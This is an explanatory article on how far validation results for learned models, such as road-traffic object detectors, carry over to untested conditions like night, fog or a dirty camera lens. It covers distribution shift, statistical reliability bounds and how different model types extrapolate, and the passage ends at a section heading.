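# Reliability of learned models outside the conditions they were tested in

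## What is a design envelope, and how does a learned model leave it?

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules a programmer wrote. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. Developers then test the program on examples they held back from training and, if the results are good enough, release it, often for years of use. The test covers only the conditions at that time, but roads, cameras and customers keep changing.

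A road-traffic detector is software that draws boxes around the cars, buses, trucks and people in a camera picture. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five such detectors on 12,424 pictures, all from clear days, then ran them without any adjustment on pictures of fog, rain, snow and night. They measured mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms. YOLO11m, the best of the five in clear weather, scored 0.68 in those conditions, 0.69 in fog, 0.52 in both rain and snow, and 0.32 at night.

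A car's camera can also get damaged or dirty. In road trials for *VALISENS* (2025), a project on cars and roadside sensors that share their data, a detector of the same family scored 0.65 through a clear lens, 0.54 through a broken one and 0.28 with a leaf over part of the glass. Each figure comes from only 50 to 60 samples. Slow wear seems less worrying than damage and dirt, because the project's first accelerated ageing tests, which used repeated heating and cooling, caused no significant gradual loss of sharpness.

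A manufacturer could validate a detector on clear days, honestly report a score of 0.68, and sell it to someone who drives on winter nights with a dirty camera lens. How useful that score is to the buyer depends on a few definitions.

### Reliability under stated conditions

Validation means measuring a finished model on cases not used in its training, to judge whether it is fit for its intended use. (Machine-learning papers often call those cases the test set, and use "validation" for cases that guide choices during training.) NIST, the US standards institute, takes its definitions from international standards and ties validation to "a specific intended use or application". Its definition of reliability ends with the words "under given conditions", so a reliability figure is meaningless unless those conditions are specified.

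Reliability is the probability that a system performs as required, without failure, for a stated time or number of demands under stated conditions. Failure probability is the chance that it fails on one demand drawn at random from a stated set of conditions. If each demand independently has failure probability p, the system completes n demands without failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, if p is 1 in 10,000, the system has about a 37% chance of completing 10,000 demands without failure.

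And p is itself an average. Write q(c) for the share of demands that arise in condition c, and p(c) for the failure probability in that condition. Then

p = Σ q(c) · p(c), summed over all the conditions.

YOLO11m missed 45% of the people in the clear-day test pictures and 64% of those in the night pictures. With the same software, the average miss rate is 47% for a car that meets a tenth of its pedestrians at night and 54% for one that meets half of them at night. Missing someone in one frame does not necessarily cause an accident, because a car's camera takes many frames a second.

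The design envelope is the range of conditions that a system's makers built and tested it for. The operational design domain, or ODD, is a written statement of the conditions in which an automated system is meant to operate, including kinds of road, speeds, weather, hours and region. The two can differ. A maker can write "night" into an ODD after very little testing at night, and the night pictures that Mahin and colleagues used contain only 22 trucks. Regulators are giving ODDs more weight. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) circulated a draft regulation on automated driving systems, which counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object within six months. The *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, from GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, covers ODDs among other requirements.

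### Three ways out of the envelope

The surroundings can change while the system stays the same, for example at night, in snow, or when road authorities introduce new signs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tested sign recognition on driving video using a small in-car computer. Unfamiliar sign designs caused errors mostly in the classifier, which can only choose among the types it learned. The detector still located these signs, but the classifier misclassified them. On unlit rural roads, the main problem was the detector, which failed to find the signs.

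The system can also change while the road stays the same. *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (Studer, Bui and colleagues, 2021) lists sensors that grow noisy with age, parts that wear, and updates to software or hardware. In its example, an update changes the units of a signal, and the model's predictions go wrong because nobody adjusts the model. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) simulated camera faults and found that most detectors still worked despite most scratches and dirt, but ice and condensation severely affected all of them.

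Sometimes the maker changes the system on purpose. In mid-2021 Tesla began to move its driver-assistance software from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and added a function to detect when the cameras' view was poor. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary by the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, that raise doubts about how well that function works in conditions such as glare. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's analysis was that a later update might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA does not claim that radar would have prevented any of them, but test results from cars with radar are for a different system. The investigation was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026)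 asked Tesla for more information.

A system can also leave its design envelope when people use it in a way that nobody tested. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) covers a lawmaker's call for the US auto safety agency to act on misuse of Tesla's driver-assistance systems. Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is meant to have a driver supervising it, and a sleeping driver can't do that, even if the road, weather and software are the same as in testing.

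### What changes, in statistical terms

Statisticians classify these departures differently. Distribution shift is any difference between the mix of cases a model was trained or tested on and the mix it is used on. Out-of-distribution (OOD) cases are those that the training or validation data do not represent.

Covariate shift is a change in how often different inputs occur, while the correct answer for each input stays the same. For example, when a commuter moves to the night shift, dark pictures from the car's camera go from rare to normal, but the correct label for a pedestrian in those pictures is still "pedestrian".

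In label shift, the mix of correct answers changes, but each kind of object looks the same as before. The clear-day training pictures contain 7,424 trucks and 2,732 buses. If a distant grey shape looks as much like a truck as a bus, "truck" is the better guess and is right 73% of the time. Beside a bus station, where nine in ten large vehicles are buses, the same guess is wrong nine times in ten.

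Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between inputs and correct answers. For example, if a country lowers its speed limit in towns from 50 to 30 km/h, the sign at the edge of town looks the same, but the correct answer is now 30.

These types do not correspond exactly to the three ways out of the envelope. The change of units is a case of concept drift, because the same number now has a different correct answer, even though nothing on the road has changed. The leaf on the lens looks like covariate shift, since the pedestrians are the same and only the pictures are unusual, until the leaf hides someone completely. Two identical pictures, one with a person behind the leaf and one without, then have different correct answers, and no model can tell them apart. Cases that involve more than one type are a problem because the standard corrections for shift generally assume a single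 type.

### Two kinds of extrapolation

Extrapolation means drawing a conclusion about conditions the data doesn't cover. A model extrapolates when it produces an answer for an input unlike anything in its training data. An assessor (the engineer, regulator or insurer who decides whether to trust the model) extrapolates when using old test results to forecast how the model will perform under new conditions. The two are easy to confuse because both go wrong at night, when the detector misses people and an assessor who expected 0.68 gets 0.32.

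The detector YOLO11m scored as well in fog as on a clear day, so on that measure it extrapolated successfully. But an assessor with only the clear-day results had no good grounds for forecasting this, because the same reasoning would have led them to expect no loss in rain or snow, and the score fell by about a quarter in each.

One good result in fog does not show that detectors are reliable in fog generally. In *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023), an older detector of the same family gave much lower confidence scores in daytime fog and came close to its dry-weather level only at short distances. The two results don't strictly conflict, because confidence and accuracy are different measures, but "fog" may be too broad a condition to use in an envelope. YOLO11m's 0.69 also includes a drop in its pedestrian score from 0.64 to 0.57 in fog, which was offset by gains on trucks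 and on buses, of which there were only 23.

An assessor's forecast can be wrong even when the model is nearly always right. For example, a system might fail once in 10,000 demands under the tested conditions and once in 1,000 under new ones. Most machine-learning engineers would call that excellent generalisation, because the system is still right 99.9% of the time, but a safety case that relied on the tested rate underestimates failures by a factor of ten. Conversely, an assessor who measures a detector's score as 0.32 at night and forecasts 0.32 for similar nights may be making a sound inference, even though the detector is poor.

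### Chance variation and lack of knowledge

Someone who knew a detector's exact failure probability still could not predict which truck it will miss next. Engineers call this chance variation aleatory uncertainty, and testing cannot remove it. Not knowing the failure probability itself is lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty. Testing can reduce it, but only for the conditions tested.

YOLO11m found 59% of the 2,205 trucks in the clear-day test. If each truck counts as an independent draw, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so testing on four times as many clear-day trucks would reduce it to about one point. At night the detector found 5 of 22 trucks, or 23%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 43%. More clear-day testing would not narrow that range.

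More night pictures would reduce the uncertainty, but they might not answer the question an assessor cares about. The clear-day and night pictures come from two separate collections, so different cameras, streets or labelling habits may explain some of the gap in scores. Another ten thousand pictures of trucks at night from the same collection would make the score for that collection more precise, but the cause of the gap would remain just as uncertain. The collection that supplied the clear-day pictures also has night scenes, and testing the model on those would be more informative.

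Raising a model's score on the existing test often does little for its reliability in other conditions. An early study funded by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compared more than 500 image models on five measures of reliability, including accuracy on slightly altered data and the ability to flag unfamiliar cases. Almost every change to the training improved one measure and left the others roughly the same. Such changes might well also fail to improve things that nobody measured, such as performance in real use. The main exception was starting from a model that had already learned a loosely related task, which improved every measure of reliability but slightly reduced accuracy on familiar data.

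### Why the envelope is hard to write down

A bridge designer picks the loads, the steel and the temperature range, and has equations that relate each of them to the structure's strength. Engine designers work in much the same way. They list the conditions that matter before anything is built. That list can be incomplete. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940 in a wind far weaker than its designers had allowed for, because they had not accounted for how the deck would oscillate. But engineers could work out what was missing and add it to their calculations.

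A learned model comes with no such list. Training determines which features of a picture its output depends on, and nobody specifies or records them. *A Possible Reason for why Data-Driven Beats Theory-Driven Computer Vision* (2019) found that detector scores can vary with camera settings that few people would think to list. An ODD that lists roads, weather and hours, for example, does not include shutter speed. The paper grouped photographs by shutter speed and gain (the electronic brightening of the signal) and scored several well-known detectors on each group. The scores matched the published ones at common settings but varied widely at rare ones. Some of that variation is probably chance, because few photographs had rare settings.

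One response is to write a longer list. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 factors that can degrade a car camera's picture, from ageing electronics to low light. It gives each factor two or three possible states and excludes combinations that make no sense. This leaves 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations in its five groups of factors, or 252 in all, which a test team could manage. But a car can have an ageing sensor, a scratched lens and a dark road at once, and combining situations across all five groups gives about 80 million. The paper leaves this problem of scale to future work on picking out the most critical situations. The catalogue of camera faults it builds on also omits some known effects, such as reflections that produce ghost objects.

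Even a complete list of conditions would use human categories, such as snow, and a detector's performance may not follow those categories. YOLO11m scored about the same on cars in snow (0.84) as on a clear day (0.83), but its score for buses fell from 0.62 on a clear day to 0.26 in the same set of snow pictures.

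## How much does a validation result prove about conditions it did not cover?

A validation result is strongest when the conditions of use match those of the test, and even then it has limits. Suppose a system handles n test demands without a single failure. Its failure probability p could be zero, or it could be small and the system lucky. The chance of that much luck is (1 − p)ⁿ. An assessor who wants 95% confidence rejects every value of p that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest remaining value solves

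(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. The upper bound on the failure probability is therefore about 3/n, so 3,000 failure-free demands support a claim that the probability is at most 1 in 1,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has a computer-based system that shuts down the reactor in an emergency. Testers put the system through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of 1 in 1,000, according to Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*.

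The calculation is valid only under certain conditions, which Bishop and Povyakalo take from the functional-safety standard IEC 61508. Each kind of demand must be as common in the tests as in use. The tests must be independent of each other, the testers must notice every failure, and there must be more than 100 tests, with no failures. A reactor protection system fits these conditions well. It resets after every shutdown, so one test does not affect the next, and the right response to every simulated emergency is to shut down.

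The bound fits a road-traffic detector less well. Consecutive video frames show nearly the same scene, so a thousand frames may amount to only a few dozen independent tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives one way to relax the independence condition. It uses conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the least favourable prior beliefs consistent with what the assessor knows. Detectors also fail sometimes in any large test, so their assessors need a version of the bound that allows for failures.

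*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a car's software must miss no more than 0.2% of stop signs, and the assessor wants 99.99% confidence that it meets this limit. In a test on 100,000 pictures of stop signs, a miss rate of 0.2% would produce about 200 misses, but the software must have fewer than 149 to allow for chance. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, and each wrong label might hide a miss, the software must have fewer than 64.

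### Failure rates too low to test

The most commonly quoted requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. The figure formally excluded software faults. Under the industry's certification guidance, developers were to follow good development practice instead, because no available method could estimate the probability of software faults with enough confidence.

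In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once every ten billion hours, so the expected wait for a single failure is 1,141,550 years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000. Even then, one failure is too few for a good estimate. They assumed that the failure probability per input stays constant and that the test reproduces real operating conditions.

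Running tests faster than real time helps if a system gets few inputs. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing covers more than a million years of inputs. But a flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that speed would save no time. Another way to shorten testing is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. For one experimental program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

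A third shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in ten billion hours. But if some inputs are hard for every team, joint failures might come once in ten million hours, over 300 times as often. A test lasting 100 years would probably not reveal the difference. In an experiment with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently.

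Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem from the other direction, asking what a failure-free run entitles someone to expect. If a system fails at a constant rate λ, the chance that it runs for t hours without failure is e^(−λt). An observer who starts out treating all values of λ as equally plausible, and then sees t₀ hours without failure, should believe that

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

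Setting t equal to t₀ gives a probability of one half. After 1,000 clean hours, the observer has an even chance of seeing another 1,000 and about a 9% chance of seeing another 10,000. To have an even chance of seeing a billion more, they would need to have seen a billion already.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that assuming complete ignorance before a test is unrealistic, since most engineers know something about the system. So they calculated how much prior belief an observer would need for 1,000 hours without failure to justify a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer must already put that chance at 46% before the test, which adds only four percentage points.

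*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) revisits an earlier argument and argues that its basic message still holds. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but this left doubt about whether the simulator was realistic and whether the program that checked the answers was right. The paper also objects that some readers had wrongly taken the earlier argument to set a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, on what anyone can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect.

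Testing can easily measure a miss rate of 0.2% for stop signs. It is harder to tell whether the test pictures represent the roads where the car will drive.

### From one environment to another

Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that the existing models could not predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Nobody knew "how to characterise the 'stress' of a software system's environment", which would have been necessary to relate the two environments.

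Structural engineers can apply a test result to loads they did not test. A beam that holds twice the expected load will very probably hold the expected load, because stress varies along a scale and the beam responds to it mostly smoothly. Software has no such scale. It fails on particular combinations of inputs, which may be no more extreme than the inputs it handles correctly. Learned models aren't much better. Snow barely changed YOLO11m's score for cars but more than halved its score for buses, so no single measure of the snow's severity would predict both.

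Bishop later found a partial solution for conventional software in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*. If a new use runs some segment of code ten times as often, any fault in that segment has ten times as many chances to cause a failure, and an assessor can adjust the reliability bound to match. This doesn't help with a typical neural network, which performs the same sequence of calculations on every picture, so counts of how often each piece of code runs are the same for day and night pictures.

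### Reweighting known error rates

A change in the mix of familiar conditions is much easier to deal with. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) describes a program that tells cats from dogs and gets 95% of cats and 85% of dogs right. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%, while another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the program's accuracy there is 90.7%. Either tester could have calculated this by weighting the separate accuracies for cats and dogs by the German proportions.

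The formula p = Σ q(c) · p(c) estimates the failure probability in a new place from the new share q(c) of each kind of input c and the old failure probabilities p(c). It works if the cats in the new place are as easy to recognise as the cats in the test. That assumption would fail in a city where most people photograph their cats at night, even if the assessor had the right share of cats.

Reweighting also needs enough tests in each condition. When no test has failed, Bishop and Povyakalo show that a safe upper bound is about three times the largest value of q(c)/n(c), where n(c) is the number of tests in condition c. In their example, 3,000 failure-free tests over five classes of demand give a bound of 0.001. The rarest class makes up 0.2% of demands, so it gets only six tests. If that class grows to 10.2% of demands in use, the exact bound rises fortyfold to 0.040, even though no test has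 failed and the system hasn't changed, because six tests without a failure are consistent with a high failure probability. With 300 more tests in the rare class, which is 10% more testing, the bound would grow by a factor of at most 2.3 if any one class's share of demands rose by the same 10 percentage points.

If a condition was never tested, there is no p(c) to reweight. Every failure probability from 0 to 1 fits the data equally well, so a cautious assessor has to assume 1. Some Bayesian methods produce a lower estimate. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) estimates the failure probability of a class after t tests without a failure as 1/(2 + t), which is one half for an untested class. But the estimate of one half comes entirely from the starting assumption that all failure probabilities are equally likely.

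### When some demands are untested

Suppose a share e of the demands in use comes from conditions that the test did not cover. Write p_in for the failure probability in the tested conditions and p_out for the failure probability in the others. Overall,

p = (1 − e) · p_in + e · p_out.

The test shows, with 95% confidence, that p_in is at most b. Nothing in the test limits p_out, except that no probability can exceed 1. Substituting the largest possible values gives

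p ≤ (1 − e)b + e.

With 3,000 failure-free demands, the upper bound on the failure rate under tested conditions is 0.001. If 1% of demands fall outside those conditions, and all of them could fail, the overall bound is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01, or about 0.011, which is about eleven times as high. More testing under the same conditions lowers the first term but not the 0.01, so the overall bound cannot fall below 0.01.

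| Failure-free demands | None untested | 0.1% untested | 1% untested | 10% untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.101 |
| 30,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0101 | 0.1001 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001001 | 0.010001 | 0.100001 |

A thousand times more testing reduces the upper bound on the failure rate by a factor of 1,000 if the test covers all demands, but by only about 9% if it leaves out 1% of them. The actual failure rate may be lower, because the system may work perfectly in the untested conditions, but the test is no evidence of that.

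If testers take a fair sample of 30 demands from the missing 1% and the system handles them all, Bishop and Povyakalo's rule brings the bound back to about 0.001. Even three million demands from the conditions already covered could not do that. The system does have to pass, and a detector that misses 64% of people at night would almost certainly fail within the first few demands.

### Putting a number on out-of-scope use

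Kläs and colleagues make the same worst-case assumption in an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. Their stop-sign software is meant for public roads in Germany, but a driver might cross into France, the authorities might redesign the sign, or new kinds of buildings and vehicles might change how the streets look. Since nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the intended scope, Kläs and colleagues assume the software fails on all of it.

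They think people can estimate the share of out-of-scope use from records of where the maker's existing cars have driven and how often signs have changed, along with deliberately pessimistic expert judgements. In their example, the share is 0.0005 at a particular time after release. That is a quarter of the failures permitted by the overall target of 0.002, so the miss rate within Germany must be at most (0.002 − 0.0005)/(1 − 0.0005), or about 0.0015.

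Checks made while the car is driving can recover some of that. If the software can reliably flag at least 30% of its own misses in Germany, the permitted miss rate rises to about 0.0021. If, in addition, half of the out-of-scope use happens abroad and satellite positioning catches 99% of those cases, the permitted rate rises to 0.0025, which is looser than the original target. Kläs and colleagues recommend using a general detector of unfamiliar pictures as a last line of defence, but leaving it out of the calculation. Nobody has a representative collection of everything unfamiliar, so the share such a detector would catch can't be estimated.

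The weak point is the estimate of 0.0005, because it rests partly on expert judgement and no test of the model can check it. Kläs and colleagues also treat the out-of-scope share as growing over time. If the share rose by 0.0005 a year, it would use up the whole target of 0.002 in four years. After that, without checks while driving, even a model that never missed a German stop sign in testing would not meet the target.

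### What unlabelled data can and cannot show

The worst case ignores whatever the assessor knows about the new conditions. Often there are plenty of pictures from them, just no labels. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, found a bound that uses such pictures. It applies to models that give a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a picture contains a stop sign. Call the tested conditions S (the source) and the new ones T (the target). For every model h in a class of possible models,

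error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½d + λ,

plus an allowance for sampling error.

Error_S(h) is the model's error rate in the tested conditions, which ordinary validation measures.

The divergence, d, measures how much S and T differ for the models in the class. Any two of these models disagree with each other at some rate in S and at some rate in T, and ½d is the largest gap between those two rates over all possible pairs. Estimating d takes no labels, because it only compares the models' answers with each other. In practice, researchers approximate d by training a classifier to tell source pictures from target pictures. The more accurately it separates them, the larger the estimated divergence.

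The last term, λ, is the error rate of h* in S plus its error rate in T, where h* is the best single model for both sets of conditions. If λ is large, no model in the class works well in both.

The proof starts from the fact that, in the new conditions T, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½d higher in T than in S, and in S they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these bounds gives the three terms.

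Measuring λ requires correct answers from the new conditions, which the assessor does not have. Suppose a country lowers its speed limit in towns from 50 to 30, and a model decides from pictures of town signs whether the limit is 50. The pictures are the same before and after, so d is zero, but the model's error rate rises from zero to 100%. Only λ reflects the change. It is 1, because any model that is right about a sign under one law is wrong about it under the other. Someone who looked only at the measurable terms would conclude that the model still works perfectly.

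Researchers generally assume that λ is small. Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, note that estimating it requires labels from both sets of conditions, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds that bounds of this kind inevitably contain a term that nobody can estimate. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) replaces λ with the distance between the correct answers in the two sets of conditions. That distance is easier to interpret, but the correct answers in the new conditions are still unknown. Methods that estimate accuracy from unlabelled data need some other assumption in place of λ.

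The bound can also be too loose to be useful. A class of large neural networks is flexible enough to contain two models that agree on every day picture and disagree on every night picture. Then ½d is 1, so the bound on the error rate is at least 100%. The sampling allowance can be even larger. It grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a class of models can fit. With a VC dimension of one million and a million unlabelled pictures from each condition, the allowance is more than 20, even though an error rate can't exceed 1.

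Germain and colleagues derived a different bound, for a group of models that vote. It uses the models' disagreement in the new conditions, which can be measured without labels, and their shared errors in the old conditions, scaled up for cases that have become more common. The scaling compares pairs of inputs and correct answers, so estimating it from inputs alone assumes that the correct answer for each input has stayed the same. For cases that never occur in the old conditions, they found no way to estimate the error without further assumptions. They bound the error these cases contribute by their share of the new conditions, which is e in the worst-case formula.

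### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

An engineer might reasonably object that no sensible detector fails on everything in an untested condition. YOLO11m found 36% of the people even at night. Dusk is similar to day, so it would be strange to treat a system that works by day as certain to fail at dusk.

To use this objection in a calculation, an assessor needs a limit on how much worse things can get. Let Δ be the largest possible increase in failure probability outside the tested conditions. The bound becomes

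(1 − e)b + e(b + Δ) = b + eΔ.

With b = 0.001, e = 0.01 and Δ = 0.05, this is 0.0015 instead of 0.011. The whole improvement depends on Δ. To justify a value for it, the assessor has to assume that similar conditions produce similar failure probabilities, and that the new condition is similar to a tested one in the ways that affect this model.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use an assumption of this kind for individual pictures. In the image collections they rely on, any two pictures with different correct labels are at least 2r apart, measured by the largest change in any pixel value. Every real picture within r of a labelled one should therefore have the same label, so testers can check the model on many small variations without labelling each one. The distance r was three to seven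 times as large as the variations that researchers usually test. But nightfall can turn a white sky black, a change much larger than r. By this measure, a picture of the same street at night can be as far from the daytime picture as an unrelated one, although a person would call the two scenes similar.

Littlewood and Strigini met the same difficulty with conventional software. People argued that a new program was trustworthy because similar programs had worked, but they had no convincing way to measure similarity. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method had succeeded on all n of its past projects, and each project counted as an independent trial, an observer with no other information should give the next project a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding.

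The same arithmetic applies to conditions. Suppose a detector has been tested in nine new conditions, such as fog, dusk and a foreign city, and its failure probability stayed within the chosen Δ each time. The probability that it will do so in a tenth is 10/11, or about 91%. This assumes that the tenth condition is drawn at random from the same pool as the others, so the figure is probably too high if the testers started with the easy ones. Testing another 10,000 pictures from the same nine conditions would not change it, because the sample size is the number of conditions.

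## How do learned models behave where they have no training data?

An assessor can't estimate the most a model's performance could worsen in an untested condition without assuming something about how the model behaves there. Training determines a model's answers only near the training examples. Further away, the answers depend mostly on the type of model the engineers chose.

### One curve, four continuations

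Suppose engineers fit several models to many examples of y = x² with x between −1 and 1. All the models match the curve almost perfectly in that range, but at x = 3, where the true value is 9, their predictions differ widely.

A decision tree divides the range of x into intervals and predicts the average output of the training examples in each one. The last interval has no upper end, so the tree predicts the same value, about 1, at x = 3 as at x = 1. Random forests and boosted trees combine many trees, so their predictions also stay constant far enough beyond the training data.

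A ReLU network consists of units that pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Adding up these units produces a chain of straight segments, and after the last bend the line continues straight. If the last segment matches the curve at x = 1, where the value is 1 and the slope is 2, the network's output at x = 3 is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5.

A Gaussian process predicts from a weighted combination of its training examples. Far from all of them, the weights shrink to almost nothing and the prediction returns to the prior mean, the value its designers assumed before seeing any data. If the prior mean is zero, the prediction is about zero. A Gaussian process also gives an uncertainty estimate, which widens away from the data, but that width comes from the prior too, not from measurements in that region.

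Kang and colleagues, in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), found that deep networks' predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs get less like the training data. The constant is usually close to the best answer a model could give without looking at the input. For a network trained to minimise squared error on evenly spread examples of the curve y = x² between −1 and 1, that best answer is the average of x² over the range, which is one third.

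| Model | Beyond the data | Answer at x = 3 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Repeats its answer at the edge | 1 | 8 |
| ReLU network (idealised) | Continues in a straight line | 5 | 4 |
| Gaussian process with zero prior | Returns to the prior | 0 | 9 |
| Network that drifts to a constant | Gives the average training answer | 0.33 | 8.67 |

The straight line comes closest only because the true curve keeps rising. If the curve levelled off at 1, as an overloaded sensor's reading might, the tree would be exactly right and the ReLU network would be wrong by 4. The examples between −1 and 1 are the same in both cases, so testing there cannot show which model to trust at 3.

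Xu and colleagues proved a general version of the straight-line result in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020). Any ReLU network has a finite number of bends, so its predictions eventually become linear as an input moves away from the origin in a straight line. They showed that in two-layer networks this happens soon after the input leaves the training range. Such a network can therefore extrapolate accurately only if the true function is nearly linear in that direction, and their networks did extrapolate well when it was.

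The theorem covers only ReLU units, but many current networks use smoother ones, such as GELU. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) measured a GELU network and found that it diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit rises in a line on one side and flattens to zero on the other.

A classifier can become falsely confident when its scores continue in straight lines beyond the training data. If the scores for "truck" and "bus" both do this, the gap between them usually keeps widening, and the stated confidence approaches 100%. This effect requires inputs that can grow without limit, but a pixel can't be brighter than white. Fog and darkness change a picture within fixed bounds and often erase the details that a classifier depends on, so its output can still drift to a constant.

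Drifting to a constant is not necessarily safe either. In the clear-day training pictures from the first section, 73% of the trucks and buses were trucks, so a classifier that drifted completely to a constant would predict "truck" with 73% confidence whatever was on the road. Most parts of most pictures contain no object, so the best constant answer for a detector is "nothing there". This may be one reason YOLO11m missed so many people at night.

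### Equal scores, different models

Models of the same type, with the same training data, can also disagree outside it. Imagine a pedestrian detector that adds up two cues:

score = a · (human outline) + (1 − a) · (shadow on the ground).

In sunshine, both cues equal 1 for every person and 0 everywhere else, so any value of a between 0 and 1 gives a perfect result. At night there are no shadows, so the score for a person falls to a. If the detector reports a person whenever the score is above 0.5, a version with a = 0.8 still finds everyone, while a version with a = 0.3 finds nobody. Both versions fit the daytime examples equally well, so the random numbers that the network starts from may determine which one training produces.

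D'Amour and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained groups of models that differed only in their random starting numbers. The models in a group scored almost the same on ordinary held-out data but differed much more on stress tests, such as artificially degraded photographs or eye scans from a type of camera absent from training.

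A stress-test result therefore applies only to the trained copy that was tested. If the maker retrains the model using the same method and gets the same validation score, the old night-time results may no longer apply. A maker who trains ten copies and releases the one with the best daytime score has not selected for performance at night.

### Where does "outside" begin?

If a model has one input and its training data range from −1 to 1, a value of 3 lies outside that range. For several inputs, the usual equivalent of the range is the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the training points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) defines interpolation as prediction inside the hull and extrapolation as prediction outside it.

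Checking whether a new input falls inside the hull of the training data works badly for pictures. A colour picture 640 pixels square consists of about 1.2 million numbers, so it is a point in a space of 1.2 million dimensions. Mahin and colleagues trained their detectors on 12,424 pictures. Three points in a room span only a flat triangle, so a fourth point placed at random will almost certainly miss it. Likewise, 12,424 pictures span a vanishingly thin slice of the space of possible pictures, so a new one almost certainly falls outside. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) concludes that checking the hull is useless once each example has more dimensions than there are examples.

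Collecting more pictures doesn't help much. When a shape has many dimensions, nearly all its volume lies close to its surface. The inner 95% of a 100-dimensional ball, measured by radius, holds only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, of the volume. So almost every new point is near the edge and more extreme in some direction than all the points before it. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that with more than about 100 dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training data, even when they come from the same source.

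*Over-parameterization* (2022) reduced pictures to 64 features each and found that classifying them still required extrapolation, to an extent it calls "significant yet limited". This result addresses the objection that real pictures vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests.

By this definition, YOLO11m was already extrapolating when it scored 0.68 on clear days, because the clear-day test pictures almost certainly lay outside the hull too. Knowing that a picture is outside the hull is therefore almost no help in predicting whether the model will get it right. The same detector scored 0.32 at night, so the clear-day result doesn't show that models extrapolate well in general. How far outside the hull a picture lies, and in which direction, may still matter. For models with only a few inputs, the hull remains a reasonable boundary, and *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint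 Learning* (2024) describes a version with an added margin for cases where the hull is too strict.

To decide whether a case is outside the training data, many researchers choose one physically important quantity, such as temperature or air pressure, and check whether it exceeds every value in that data. This test is easy to apply, but it ignores everything else about the case.

### Withholding the edge of the data

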